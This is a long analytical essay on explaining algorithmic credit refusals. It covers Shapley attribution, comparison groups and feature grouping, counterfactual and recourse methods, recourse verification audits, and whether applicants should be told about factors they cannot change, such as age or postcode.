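Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time scores both at zero. Shapley's method would split the penalty between them. For an overseer, the zero may be the worse error. A model might penalize anyone who has either a certain postcode or a certain bank branch, and the one-at-a-time test would show no effect from either factor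 for an applicant with both.

To see what the Wells Fargo procedure treats as a good notice, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote it as a score for comparing notices of equal length:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here *N* is the set of *k* factors named in the notice, and *D* is a random group of factors that the lender resets to the approved profile's values. The first term is the resulting fall in the applicant's risk score, and the second is the share of the named factors that are in *D*. A notice scores well if the risk tends to fall most when *D* includes many of the factors it names. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights on groups of different sizes, ranking notices by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the average Shapley contribution of their named factors.

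They then ask which parts of the procedure credit law supports, and find good grounds for a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and one of the official methods uses people at or just above the pass mark. The applicant also learns more about where they fell short from a nearby reference. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a much stronger profile, with a 1.6 percent predicted chance of default in an example where the lender approves anyone up to 25 percent.

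How to treat interactions remains unsettled. Dividing a joint effect among factors avoids counting it twice, but no rule defines principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares of the gap. The aims of teaching applicants and correcting errors favor naming whichever factor would make the biggest difference, but the either-or penalty shows that this can't be the whole rule. Shanklin and colleagues offer no alternative, so a lender could defend either ranking.

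This makes it harder to check a lender's work. CFPB examiners found that auto lenders had not validated their processes for selecting reasons, and told them to do so. But a lender can pass one reasonable test and fail another. One common test checks whether the named factors are enough to reproduce the model's output, and another checks whether removing those factors changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which three published tests each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

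### When the comparison changes

The choice of comparison group can affect the leading reason given for a refusal more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov explained simulated refusals twice, comparing each refused applicant first with a random sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the refused applicants. When they kept the sample fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for 7 percent.

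Comparing people only with similar people hides whatever they have in common, although it sounds fair and often makes for better advice. Suppose the fictional lender compares the applicant only with people from the same postcode group who narrowly passed. They also score 5 on postcode, so the applicant has no shortfall there. To reach 100, they need 20 extra points from another factor. Suppose those points come from income, where they average 40 and the wider group averaged 20. The applicant has 52 points for income, so income is not a reason either. The letter lists utilization, inquiries, credit history and time in job, but does not show that people from this area need a higher income to pass.

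That comparison may not be lawful. It drops the factor that the official pass-mark method ranks first, so its results are hard to call "substantially similar". But the interpretation expressly allows comparison with all applicants, which can drop the same factor. If nearly all of the lender's applicants came from low-scoring areas, the average postcode score might be only 7. With the other averages unchanged, the postcode shortfall would be 2, and postcode would rank fifth. This requires a lopsided pool of applicants, but such a lender would be penalizing most of its applicants for where they live, and few of their letters would list postcode as a reason.

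The way an explanation represents a feature can also make the applicant look more typical. Hwang and colleagues used SHAP to explain a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and changed only how the explanation represented age, from exact years to 12 equal bands. For one person, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. Across their tests, such changes moved age by as many as 20 places, and merging White and Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A lender could exploit this, but analysts also put ages into bands and merge small categories for ordinary reasons.

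### Does grouping related features help?

The obvious fix for the divided postcode is to rank groups of related features instead of single ones. Nair and colleagues recommend this for highly correlated features, replacing all of them at once as if they were one feature. This works on the points table, where the ten area features form one group worth 20 points and "area" returns to the top of the list.

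Grouping related measures also helped in their own data. For one refused applicant, three overlapping measures of overdue debt ranked first, second and fourth, so three of the reasons in a four-reason notice would have described the same problem. As a group, these measures account for 76 percent of the gap and credit age accounts for 30 percent, with small offsets from balances and utilization. The lender has to recalculate the contribution of each group, because interactions between measures can make it differ from the sum of their separate contributions. For example, the two balance measures came to −0.17 when added together and −0.33 when treated as a group.

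The result depends on how the lender groups the features. Suppose the developer groups them by financial topic, putting three area features with card utilization, four with credit history and three with time in job. The three groups then lower the score by 14, 12 and 9 points, and inquiries still lower it by 5. Neighborhood data account for 20 of the 35 points in those three groups, yet all three group names seem to describe the applicant's own conduct. This is worse than not grouping at all. It is probably also unlawful, because "length of credit history" does not accurately describe house prices on the applicant's street. A lender that grouped features by what they describe would keep the ten area features together.

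An overseer looking for discrimination would want to group features by how well they predict ethnicity, alone or in combination. One such group could include features from every heading on the list, and neither official method requires grouping them this way.

Broader headings also make the labels vaguer. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" does not show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Likewise, the heading "area" would return the neighborhood to the letter without showing whether house prices, renters or bank branches counted against the applicant. The lender could calculate that breakdown, but the notice rules don't require the lender to send it.

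## Does advice on what to change hide what cannot be changed?

After listing its reasons for refusing an applicant, a lender could add a paragraph on how to qualify next time. To write it, the lender has to search for a change that would turn the refusal into an approval.

### The nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organizations give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions about people. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

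Many altered applications would win approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the applicant's real data. A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal weights until the outputs fit the training examples. To find a counterfactual, the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* the altered data, *f* the model and *y′* the desired output. The first term penalizes distance from the desired output, and the second penalizes distance from the applicant's real data. The computer raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

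The distance *d* has to put pounds of income and years in a job on one scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by that feature's typical spread in the data, its median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Measuring distance this way tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which suits a short letter.

These formulas allow the search to change someone's race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Models trained on this data tend to learn a bias against Black students. For five students, the researchers then asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade, which is 0 on its scale.

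| Student | Earlier grades | Entrance exam | Race | Prediction | Change that gives an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 39.0 | White | 0.17 | Exam score of 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 48.0 | White | 0.54 | Exam score of 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black | −0.77 | Exam score of 33.5, and White |
| 4 | 2.4 | 28.5 | Black | −0.83 | Exam score of 35.8, and White |
| 5 | 2.7 | 18.3 | White | −0.57 | Exam score of 34.9 |

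Students 3 and 4 can't act on an explanation that they would do better if they were White, but it gives an overseer very clear evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the output depends on the data. The explanations for the three White students never mention race, although the same network scored them. One of them, student 5, had lower grades and a much lower exam score than student 3 but still got a higher prediction.

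Even this unrestricted search therefore does not reliably detect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues expect that large-scale statistical analysis will usually find systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

### Why the postcode drops out

Later methods forbid changes that nobody can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, pointed out that Wachter and colleagues' method could tell people to alter an immutable attribute. Their own version is:

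$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The *action* *a* lists a change for each feature, +1 stands for approval, and *A(x)* is the set of changes open to this applicant. The search returns the easiest action that leads to approval. The constraints can be quite detailed, for example that an education level can only rise or that the number of credit cards must be a whole number. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero.

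Ustun and colleagues designed the method for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A scorecard works in much the same way. For such a model, the condition for approval becomes:

$$\sum_{j\ \text{changeable}} w_j a_j\ \ge\ -\sum_{\text{all } j} w_j x_j$$

The weights are *w*, and the right-hand sum includes a constant that sets the pass mark. The right side is the applicant's shortfall, which depends on every feature. The left side is what the applicant can gain from the changeable features alone. A heavily weighted immutable feature can therefore increase the shortfall but can't appear in the answer, which consists only of changes on the left.

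The fictional applicant is 8 points short. Suppose the lender treats the postcode as fixed, does not suggest changing income, and assumes that each of the other features can rise no higher than the average at the pass mark. The shortest advice is then to gain 8 points on card utilization. The table below shows what happens to this advice if the lender penalizes the postcode more heavily and changes nothing else.

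| Points for postcode | Shortfall | Shortest advice that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the original case) | 8 | Card utilization |
| 0 | 13 | Card utilization and recent inquiries |
| −4 | 17 | Card utilization, recent inquiries and length of credit history |
| −7 | 20 | All four changeable features |
| −8 | 21 | None |

As the postcode penalty grows, the applicant gets a longer list of things to improve, until no advice can change the prediction. The advice never mentions the postcode, even though the postcode is the only thing that differs between the rows.

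Offering the applicant more options doesn't bring it back. Ustun and colleagues show how to list several sets of changes that would each reverse a decision. They call this list a *flipset* and suggest adding one to adverse action notices. In the original case the applicant has three short options:

- Gain 8 points on card utilization.
- Gain 5 on recent inquiries and 4 on length of credit history.
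- Gain 5 on recent inquiries and 3 on time in job.

All three draw on the same permitted changes, so the postcode can't appear in any of them.

People do sometimes move, so the lender could treat the postcode as changeable, but it would probably get the same advice. Moving to an area worth 8 more points would solve the problem as well as lowering the card balance, but any sensible measure of difficulty would rate moving as far harder. So a feature can be left out of the advice merely because it is hard to change.

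Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that the actions in a flipset do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction and are not meant to reveal how the model works. A flipset that omits the postcode is therefore working as designed.

### When advice passes for a reason

Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may conceal reliance on race because these methods rank features by how hard they are to change. They argue that features that are hard or impossible to change may be exactly the ones a list of principal reasons should highlight.

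If the search for Student 3 in the law school example had to keep race fixed, it would presumably return only higher grades or a higher exam score, so the results would not show that the network used race. The student would learn, correctly, that a higher exam score would have been enough, and might conclude that the exam was the problem.

An applicant who mistakes advice on what to change for the reason behind a decision may never think to contest that decision. Barocas and colleagues base their argument on how the methods work and did not test how applicants interpret the advice, so they show that it can mislead but not how often it does.

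They also point out how much the lender decides. In one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income might be equivalent to a year in the job, while in a competitor's the figure might be $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. A lender also has to choose which outcome the advice aims for, and it could explain how to qualify for the loan at the interest rate that earns it the most. By the same reasoning, a lender that would rather not mention a feature could rate it as very hard to change and leave it out without writing anything false.

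### When ordinary reasons make bad advice

Recourse methods nevertheless solve a real problem, because applicants often can't use the reasons that lenders normally give. To measure this, Cheon and colleagues give each feature a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the decision:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=\text{approval}\ \big|\ a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

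The set *A*<sub>j</sub>*(x)* contains the permitted changes to feature *j* and any automatic effects they have on other features. For instance, a person who adds two years to their account history also gets two years older.

Their small example is a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor, whom the model refuses.

| Feature | Possible new values | Model's decision | Responsiveness score |
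|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1 or 0 | Approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Yes | Approve | 1 |
| Age | None | No change to test | 0 |

A letter based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the number of loans second. It would leave out age, whose score is zero by definition. Age would score zero whether the model ignored it or refused everyone under 25 who had three loans and no guarantor, so an overseer cannot learn from that score whether age affected the decision.

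Cheon and colleagues tested ordinary explanations on three public lending datasets: one from the credit-scoring company FICO, a widely used German dataset, and one from a contest on the data science site Kaggle. They trained several models on each dataset and explained every refusal with up to four top-scoring features. The results below are for logistic regression, a standard linear model. The last five rows are percentages of the people it refused.

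| | FICO | German | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 5,842 | 1,000 | 120,268 |
| Refused by the model | 56.1% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Could reverse the refusal by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Had to change several features together | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Had a fixed prediction | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP named no feature that would work alone | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
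| LIME named no feature that would work alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

On the FICO data, more than three-quarters of SHAP explanations gave the applicant nothing that would reverse the refusal by itself. This was mostly due to the model rather than SHAP, because about 59 percent of refused applicants either had a fixed prediction or needed several changes at once, so no method could have named a single feature that worked. SHAP found a useful feature for a little over half of the other 41 percent. On the German data, it found none for anyone, although nearly three-quarters of refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one feature.

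A SHAP list that fails this test as advice may still describe accurately which factors counted, but applicants can easily take it as advice. One SHAP explanation of a fixed prediction in the FICO data cited the average age of the person's accounts and their revolving debt. Both sound like things to work on, but no change to either would have helped.

An obvious fix is to remove immutable features, such as age, from the SHAP list and move the next ones up. On the FICO data, this raised the share of explanations with at least one useful feature from 22.7 to 29.7 percent. The gains were larger on the German data, from zero to 34.9 percent, and on the Kaggle data, from 53.2 to 66.9 percent. But an overseer reading the revised letters would no longer see any mention of age, and on the FICO data only seven more applicants in a hundred would get useful advice.

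Responsiveness scores do much better for applicants. A letter based on them names only features that could reverse the decision if changed alone, and it names an average of 2.3 on the FICO data. But such a letter can also omit information an overseer needs. For one person in the Kaggle data whom a more complex model refused, SHAP listed four features, including age and credit utilization, none of which the person could use to reverse the decision. The responsiveness method listed monthly income and whether the person had multiple credit lines, the only two features that would work. Only the SHAP list would give a lead to someone checking for age discrimination.

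Developers can lose information too. For another applicant in the Kaggle data, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have won approval was a drop of at least 581. A letter that named income without a direction would have led this person to try to earn more. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could restrict the list to features that work in the direction people expect. That would spare applicants some absurd advice, but the letter would no longer show developers that the model penalizes someone for earning more, which they would want to know.

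### Refusals that nothing would reverse

If every feature has a responsiveness score of zero, either the applicant must change several features together or the prediction is fixed. Cheon and colleagues propose warning applicants who need several changes that the features work together. If the prediction is fixed, the lender would withhold the explanation and could notify developers or regulators instead.

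The proposal reflects the fact that the applicant and the overseer need different messages. But a US lender could not withhold the explanation, because it owes the applicant the principal reasons for its decision. Cheon and colleagues argue that any explanation of a prediction the person cannot change can be harmful, since it may encourage pointless effort. That is true of advice, but it doesn't settle whether people are also owed facts they can't use.

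The alert would at least give overseers information that the letter doesn't. With logistic regression on the FICO data, it would cover 22.2 percent of refusals. That probably underestimates how many people have no way to succeed, because Cheon and colleagues assumed only restrictions that nobody would dispute, and real applicants also face constraints such as rent and childcare.

The problem is that a lender would send the alert only when the applicant has no way to succeed, whether or not an immutable feature counted heavily. The fictional applicant can succeed by paying down a card, so no regulator would hear about the postcode, although it took off more points than the next three features together. If the lender set the postcode at −7, the applicant could succeed only by improving four things at once, but there would still be no alert. Cheon and colleagues leave testing for discrimination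 to separate audits and do not present their method as such a test.

### The same search in an overseer's hands

Overseers can use the mathematics of recourse to audit models. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes giving people recourse from checking whether a model offers it, which it calls *recourse verification*. A lender advising an applicant needs to find the easiest action that would change the decision, while an auditor verifying recourse only needs to know whether any such action exists.

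Their method starts by listing every version of the applicant that permitted changes could produce, called the *reachable set*. The auditor then runs the model on each version. A single approval proves that the applicant has recourse. If the model refuses every version and the list is complete, no permitted change can alter the prediction. If the model refuses every version but the list is incomplete, the method gives no verdict. The auditor needs no access to the model's internal workings and can use the same list to test other models.

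In Kothari and colleagues' toy example, the inputs are whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. A repeat applicant who is at least 60 can't become a first-time applicant or get younger, so their reachable set contains only their current inputs. The most accurate model denies loans to exactly this group of 42 people, 15 of whom would have repaid.

An overseer can't reliably tell whether a refused person has recourse by running an ordinary advice tool. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, on refusals by an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. On the FICO data, DiCE suggested an impossible set of changes to 42.1 percent of the people refused. It found no changes to suggest for another 42.7 percent, though about half of them did have recourse.

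Ustun and colleagues' method can prove that no permitted action works, but it handles only restrictions that apply to one feature at a time. With logistic regression, it gave impossible advice to 41.1 percent of people. When Kothari and colleagues imposed only simple restrictions, such as whole numbers and features that can only increase, about 99 percent of refused applicants appeared to have recourse, but the true figure was 77.8 percent. Such problems may be hard to spot from published results. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed and Khotanlou, 2026) reports that existing frameworks for comparing recourse methods do not systematically check whether the methods reproduce their original claims. The benchmark it introduces does this for 27 methods.

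Verification also helps developers choose between models. On the FICO data, Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model and a random forest, another tree-based model, were about equally accurate, but 22.3 percent of the XGBoost model's refusals were fixed, compared with 31.3 percent of the random forest's. For the XGBoost model that Cheon and colleagues trained on the same data, the figure was 53.1 percent. The teams may have tuned their models or restricted changes differently, but either way, whether a prediction is fixed depends partly on developers' choices.

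When a search shows that a person cannot change their prediction, an overseer can look for the feature responsible by treating an immutable feature as changeable and running the search again. Ustun and colleagues did this with a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers and traced the lack of recourse to a single feature, whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with whether the person had defaulted *recently*, which can change with time.

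Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, applied the same idea to criminal justice. They trained models on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State to predict who would be arrested again within three years of release. For 17.3 percent of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, even having no prior arrests would not have changed the prediction. When the researchers allowed one immutable feature at a time to change, age at release and a record of drug abuse made the most difference. The models were relying on these features rather than on criminal history, and an explanation limited to changeable features would leave that out.

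Recourse advice has to limit *A(x)*, the set of changes considered, to things the person can do, but an overseer can include whatever changes make the best test, even impossible ones such as erasing an arrest. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) audited Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool for sentencing this way. They held age and gender fixed and let every other feature vary, including criminal history. The audit found two groups, defined only by age and gender, whose members could never get a low-risk rating. According to Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, third parties had audited the tool periodically without detecting the problem.

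Lawless and colleagues' method tests whole groups at once and needs the model but no data about individuals, so it can cover people who have not yet applied, whom an audit of known individuals can miss. On the FICO data, checking only the people in the training set wrongly cleared 37.4 percent of the 155 groups tested, although each of those groups could include someone with a fixed prediction. The method works only for linear models, and a prediction counts as fixed only if no change open to the person would alter it. Kothari and colleagues recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

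Differences in how hard recourse is can expose a problem that a yes-or-no test would miss. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35. They measured difficulty by how many percentiles a person would have to move, up or down, on at least one feature. For the median young adult, this was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The gap between the models was smaller for other ages. A young applicant's flipset would list only the changes they needed to make, so nobody could tell from it alone that older applicants had it easier.

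These tests could all miss the fictional lender, because its applicant has recourse and paying down a card may not be especially hard. An overseer who suspects the postcode has to change only the postcode and hold everything else fixed. On the points table, that change alone turns the refusal into an approval. Wachter and colleagues contrast their method with a fairness test of this kind, which changes a person's race and requires the decision to stay the same. The calculation is easy for anyone who can run the model, but the overseer first has to think of testing the postcode, and a letter about card utilization would give them no reason to.

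## Should people be told about factors they cannot change?

Ruth and Martin are fictional loan applicants, both 65. Ruth's lender deducts 30 points for her age, which leaves her 10 points short of approval. Another $20,000 in savings would earn her those 10 points. Martin's lender uses the toy model from Cheon and colleagues that refuses everyone aged 60 or over. Ruth has recourse while Martin's prediction is fixed, but both were refused mainly because of their age.

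A US lender would have to list age as a principal reason in both letters. Philosophers disagree about whether that is good for the applicants. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) name two positions in *Explanation Hacking*. The *recourse-first* view is that giving people feasible steps toward a different decision is ethically better than any other kind of explanation. The *understanding-first* view, which they defend, is that it is better to help people understand the decision they got.

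### The case for feasible steps

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, make the best-known case for recourse. They imagine someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good life involves long-term plans, in which each step depends on earlier ones.
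2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of those steps, and sometimes decide against people.
3. A person can plan around a refusal only if they know what would lead to a better decision.
4. People therefore need a dependable way to get refusals reversed, and need to know that they have it.

None of this requires the lender to omit age. To justify omitting it, a defender of recourse-first must also argue that naming a fixed factor wastes the applicant's effort or discourages them. Ruth might well see "age" at the top of the letter and give up, although she could qualify. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Barocas and colleagues call for research on what people do after reading such explanations.

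Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry that advice can also discourage people by asking too much of them. If a would-be pilot's only route to a license is risky eye surgery, recommending it implies that anyone who declines is to blame for not getting one. This is a reason to be careful with advice, but not to hide fixed factors. Martin would probably blame himself less if he knew that his age had determined the outcome.

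For people with no reasonable option, they propose a letter stating that recourse is probably not feasible. It would still describe the least burdensome route and include a warning about how burdensome it would be. They would also count how often lenders send this letter, since a high count would point to a problem with the system. Martin has no route at all, so his letter would contain only the bad news. It would save him pointless effort but not explain why he was refused.

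### The case for understanding

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's argument can also be set out in steps:

1. People have a right to know why a system decided against them, partly so that they can challenge the decision.
2. Knowing why means grasping the main factors behind the decision, and not just some change that would have reversed it.
3. Recourse explanations leave out a main factor whenever the person can't change it.
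4. Every decision should therefore come with an explanation of the main factors, whether or not it also comes with advice.

Their own example is a 65-year-old whose age counted most in a loan refusal. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Both explanations are true, but only the first shows that age was the main reason.

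They make three objections to recourse-first. One is that it deflects responsibility, which they illustrate with a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer used illegally flammable materials. When the tenants ask why it spread so fast, a landlord who thought like a recourse researcher would reply that it would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The tenants could do all this in their next apartment, but the answer is absurd because it hides the developer's fault and the tenants' grounds for a claim. Recourse advice likewise presupposes that the model is fair, which Ruth has reason to doubt.

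They also object that recourse advice rests on hidden assumptions. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan ignores barriers to changing careers. Standard methods assume that a given change is about equally hard for everyone and that people can make it quickly, even if it means paying off $50,000. Advice to cut "non-essential" spending involves a value judgment, for instance about whether church donations are essential. These criticisms are sound, but better advice would answer most of them, so they do little to show that Ruth should be told her age was a factor.

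The last objection, *explanation hacking*, is stronger. A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactual explanations of one decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare searching through them to p-hacking, in which researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. A lender could search until it found a true statement that suited it, such as the one about Ruth's savings. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to commit to a method in advance.

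Their own proposal doesn't include a method for finding the main factors, and they concede that counterfactual methods may not be suited to finding them. As the credit examples with interacting factors showed, two defensible methods can rank the same factors differently.

### Judging advice as advice

The two views are easier to reconcile if recourse isn't an explanation. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that it is a recommendation, since a person can get an explanation without a recommendation, or a recommendation without an explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, similarly distinguish "contrastive explanations" from "consequential recommendations".

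Sullivan and Verreault-Julien judge recommendations using the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which measures how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be, not only by their resources. Two people with the same income can differ greatly in their ability to save $20,000, for example if one supports a sick relative. Recommendations should be ones the person could really carry out, and they should vary in how long they take and what they cost. There should not be too many, because a long list can make it harder to act on any of them.

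By this standard, Ruth's savings advice can be good advice even though it omits her age, as long as the lender doesn't present it as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this solution. When the advice differs from the main reasons for a decision, they would give both and call the advice a recommendation. Martin has no use for a recommendation, so his lender can offer him only an explanation.

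Even as advice, though, Ruth's letter may be worse if it leaves out her age. If she needs two years to save the money, she will be 67 when she reapplies, and the lender may deduct more points for her age. The model may also have changed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes courses to reach a university's grade cutoff but finds that the cutoff has risen. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. The lender could solve it by honoring its advice until a stated date. Without that promise, Ruth needs to know that age counts to decide whether saving is worth it.

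### Who decides what is helpful?

A lender that leaves out age for Ruth's sake has judged what is good for her. Barocas and colleagues call this the *autonomy paradox*. Explanations are supposed to give people back some control over their lives, but a short explanation leaves out most factors, so the lender has to decide which ones will be useful. It doesn't know whether Ruth could put off retirement or is caring for someone. Guessing would be paternalistic, but collecting data on her health, family and plans would invade her privacy, which is also part of her autonomy.

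People sometimes gain control by giving up information and letting someone else choose, as when they hire a lawyer. But lawyers, unlike lenders, have a legal duty to act in their client's interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring such a duty for companies that explain their decisions, or at least requiring them to disclose how they generate explanations.

Deciding which factors people can change also requires judgment. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that researchers have treated opening a savings account as something anyone can do, though an undocumented immigrant may not be able to. They would leave these decisions to panels that include the people affected.

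The understanding-first view reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A lender reporting the factors that counted most doesn't need to know about Ruth's private life, but it still has to decide how many factors count as "main". If it instead decides that she is better off not knowing that her age counted, it also avoids a complaint.

### Gaming, trade secrets and overload

Lenders have practical reasons to disclose less. One is that a competitor could copy a model by submitting many applications and studying the answers, and explanations make this easier. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to protect models without giving false explanations. Their models refuse anyone who meets at least one of a set of rules, such as "income below $5,000". Instead of revealing that rule, the lender adds a condition that the applicant also happens to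 meet, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the description reveals less about whom else it refuses. Formally, the lender chooses the explanation *e* that solves

$$\min_{e\,\supseteq\, r}\ \text{number of people in the data who fit } e\quad\text{subject to}\quad |e|\le \ell$$

where *r* is the set of conditions in the rule that the applicant met and ℓ is the maximum number of conditions.

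Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets against simulated attackers who could submit 2,000 applications. On the two larger datasets, attackers usually copied the model less accurately than when the lender revealed the original rule, and sometimes only slightly more accurately than when it gave no explanation. The difference was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 people.

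However, their definition of a faithful explanation is too weak for an overseer, because it lets a lender cite only one of the rules behind a refusal and note that there may be others. If Ruth was refused under both an income rule and an age rule, she might hear only about income. The added conditions might also lead someone refused only for low income to wrongly suspect that age counted against them. A US lender probably could not leave out rules or add conditions in this way, because it may not omit a principal reason and must accurately describe the factors it used.

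Keeping a model secret is also no reason to prefer advice to explanation, because advice can reveal more. Zhong and colleagues decline to offer recourse partly because telling someone which change would reverse a decision reveals that the model uses that feature. Telling Ruth to "save another $20,000" reveals more about her lender's model than telling her that age was a factor.

Concerns about gaming apply even less to fixed factors, since Ruth can't make herself younger. The easiest factors to game are those people can change with little effort, which recourse advice tends to name. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the examples of a job applicant who fakes a smile for software that scores video interviews, and one who changes their name to Jared because a screening tool favors it. A postcode falls in between, because an applicant could borrow a relative's address.

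Overload is a more serious problem. Barocas and colleagues accept that someone shown a complete model might find it overwhelming and prefer a few instructions. Adding "age" to Ruth's letter would not overwhelm her, but a letter that covered every possible ground for complaint might. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a job applicant who would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex had been different. To rule out discrimination, the employer has to test every combination of the factors it may not use. With one alternative value per factor, two factors give 3 combinations and eight give 255. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. The limit matters because free exploration could reveal enough to reconstruct the model, as Barocas and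 colleagues warn.

### A complaint needs a suspicion

Huang and Grote point out that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes that the person and the decision maker are cooperating, while contesting concerns a past decision and sets them against each other. People also need different facts for each, because the factors that a decision maker is not allowed to use tend to be ones that people can't easily change.

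They also separate the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to start a review, which only has to show a serious possibility of error. The word "age" in Ruth's letter would be enough to start a review, since US credit rules forbid scoring systems from counting an elderly applicant's age against them. If the letter contains only advice, she may spend two years saving to make up for a penalty the lender had no right to impose. She is also the first person outside the company who could question the decision, and if she doesn't know about the penalty, a regulator that waits for complaints will not hear from her. The lender should therefore tell her that her age counted against her.

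Some complaints are about mistakes in a person's file. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want letters with recourse advice to invite an appeal from anyone who already meets the recommended values but whose file doesn't show it. That would help Ruth if the lender had recorded her savings wrongly, but not if it had recorded her age wrongly and left age out of the letter.

Naming the main factors will not always be enough. In objecting to the understanding-first view, Huang and Grote point out that an applicant might have succeeded if they had been of another race, even if race was not the main reason for the refusal. They think this should be enough to contest the decision, but a list of main reasons could leave race out. When the factor is a proxy, the person needs to know more than that it counted. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned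 down after personality tests. His case depended on the test results having led to the rejections, but it also required showing that his illness had lowered his scores and was irrelevant to the work.

Getting a decision reversed is harder than getting it reviewed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show that common explanation methods can reveal that a model makes mistakes about people similar to the applicant, but not that it was wrong about the applicant. They identify better grounds for reversal: equally good models give different results for the applicant, the lender's data are wrong, or the lender has overlooked decisive evidence. Their argument covers only decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standards, not claims that the standards themselves are unlawful.

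In the records behind Martin's lender's model, 10 of the 40 people who were at least 60 and had the required savings repaid their loans, but the model rejects everyone in that group. If Martin knows he was rejected because of his age, he can challenge the rule itself or show the lender evidence that he would repay.

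## Could an overseer find discrimination by reading the notices?

Martin's letter lists his age, which is about as much evidence of discrimination as a single notice can contain. Most notices contain less, even when the lender is discriminating, because each explains only one decision and discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares several decisions.

### Why one letter shows so little

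Suppose two people apply to the fictional lender and each scores 97, three points short of the pass mark. A loan officer waives the shortfall for a White applicant and refuses a Black applicant, whose letter cites card utilization. That applicant did lose points on card utilization, so nothing in the letter looks wrong. The problem appears only when an overseer compares the two files and asks why one person got a waiver. Disparate treatment is usually detected through comparisons like this between similar people. Denial notices contain at most half of the comparison, because the lender doesn't send one to the person it approved.

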